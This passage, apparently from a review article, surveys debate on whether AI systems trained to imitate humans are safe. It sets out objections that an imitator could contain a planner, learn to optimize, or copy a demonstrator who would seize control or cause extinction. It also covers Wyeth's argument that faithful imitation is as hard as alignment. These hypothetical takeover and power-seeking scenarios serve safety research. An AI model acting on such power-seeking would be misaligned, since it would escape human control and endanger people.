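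Eliezer Yudkowsky also objects that a system that imitates people who plan must contain a planner, which could decide to take control. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planner only computes a plan. For example, to predict what a manager would write, it might work out which emails would get a factory built. The factory gets built only if something sends those emails, and predicting them doesn't require sending them. The planner also only has to plan as well as the manager does. This reply seems sound for a system that only predicts. But an imitator put to work sends its emails, so its safety depends on whether they are the ones the manager would have written.

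David Krueger suggested that "achieve X optimally" may be a simpler description of some human actions than "achieve X as a person would". An imitator might then learn to achieve X optimally, which could include taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever acted optimally in that sense, so a capable predictor could easily tell the two apart. A model in which people act like people in most situations and like perfect optimizers in a few would also be more complicated than one in which they always act like people.

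### Objections about people

Other critics have attacked the premises about humans. When Vasco Grilo shared the paper by Cohen and Hutter on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, Matthew Barnett agreed that imitation learning is probably safe but found the paper's argument weak. Barnett wrote that no one has taken control of humanity because no one has been able to, so there are no data on what people would do if they could.

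Grilo answered that few people keep seeking power once they are comfortable, so someone given $10 million would not usually take large risks to reach $10 trillion. Grilo added that people tend to gain power gradually, and that many imitators would exist at once and limit one another. Barnett replied that it would be surprising if, given the chance, fewer than one person in ten would take $10 trillion without broad consent.

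Barnett seems right about the evidence. About 100 billion people have lived, so the rule of three would put the rate of taking total control below about 3 in 100 billion lives. But that bound applies to lives with ordinary human powers, so it doesn't cover a million fast copies of one person working together. Barnett expects imitators to be safe because they will not be powerful enough to take control, and considers this a poor guarantee for the long run.

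Geoffrey Miller objected that some people do want mass death, and that someone could train an imitator on them. Grilo thought such groups would lack the money to train the most powerful models, and that few people who call for human extinction would cause it themselves. But an imitator of ordinary people could still be dangerous even if "very few" of them would cause extinction. Suppose one demonstrator in 10,000 would do so if able to, and the imitator copies a randomly chosen demonstrator in each run. Over 10,000 runs in which the imitator is able to cause extinction, the chance that it copies such a person at least once is 63%.

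### Is faithful imitation as hard as alignment?

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth claims that faithful imitation and alignment are about equally hard. An AI system that faithfully imitated someone would have that person's values and so be aligned with them. Conversely, Wyeth proposes that it is very difficult in practice to build a system that is smarter than a person and aligned with that person unless it contains something like a full copy of them. For example, Wyeth predicts that if inferring what someone wants from their behavior ever works well, it will be because the system's model of the person has become about as detailed as such a copy.

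Wyeth calls a copy "faithful" if it keeps acting as the person would in new circumstances and over long periods. The theorems guarantee much less, since even an exact match covers only the kind of run that was recorded. So a company could meet the theorems' standard perfectly without having solved alignment in Wyeth's sense.

The claim that alignment requires a copy is harder to assess. Wyeth offers it as a hypothesis, without proof. Safety can be easier than alignment. For example, a mail server can block outside addresses without any model of the employee. Wyeth mentions a similar exception, a confined superintelligence that only supplies mathematical proofs for a computer to check, but sees risks even there and doubts the approach would work for less precise tasks.

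Critics have also questioned whether a perfect copy would be good for anyone other than the person copied. *3. Uploading* argues that copies of people would not be aligned with humanity, because people are not aligned with one another. A commenter on Wyeth's post made the same point about ruthless executives and politicians. Wyeth suggested copying more than ten people once the technology has been well tested, and perhaps eventually everyone, so that the other copies could restrain the dangerous ones, as people do now. That would work only if no small group of copies became much more powerful than the others.

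The same commenter asked what would happen if one company used only human copies while another built minds that had far larger memories and did not resemble people. Wyeth accepts that pure imitation would almost certainly gain less from extra computing power than current methods do, and places some hope in regulation or a pause on the more dangerous kinds of AI.
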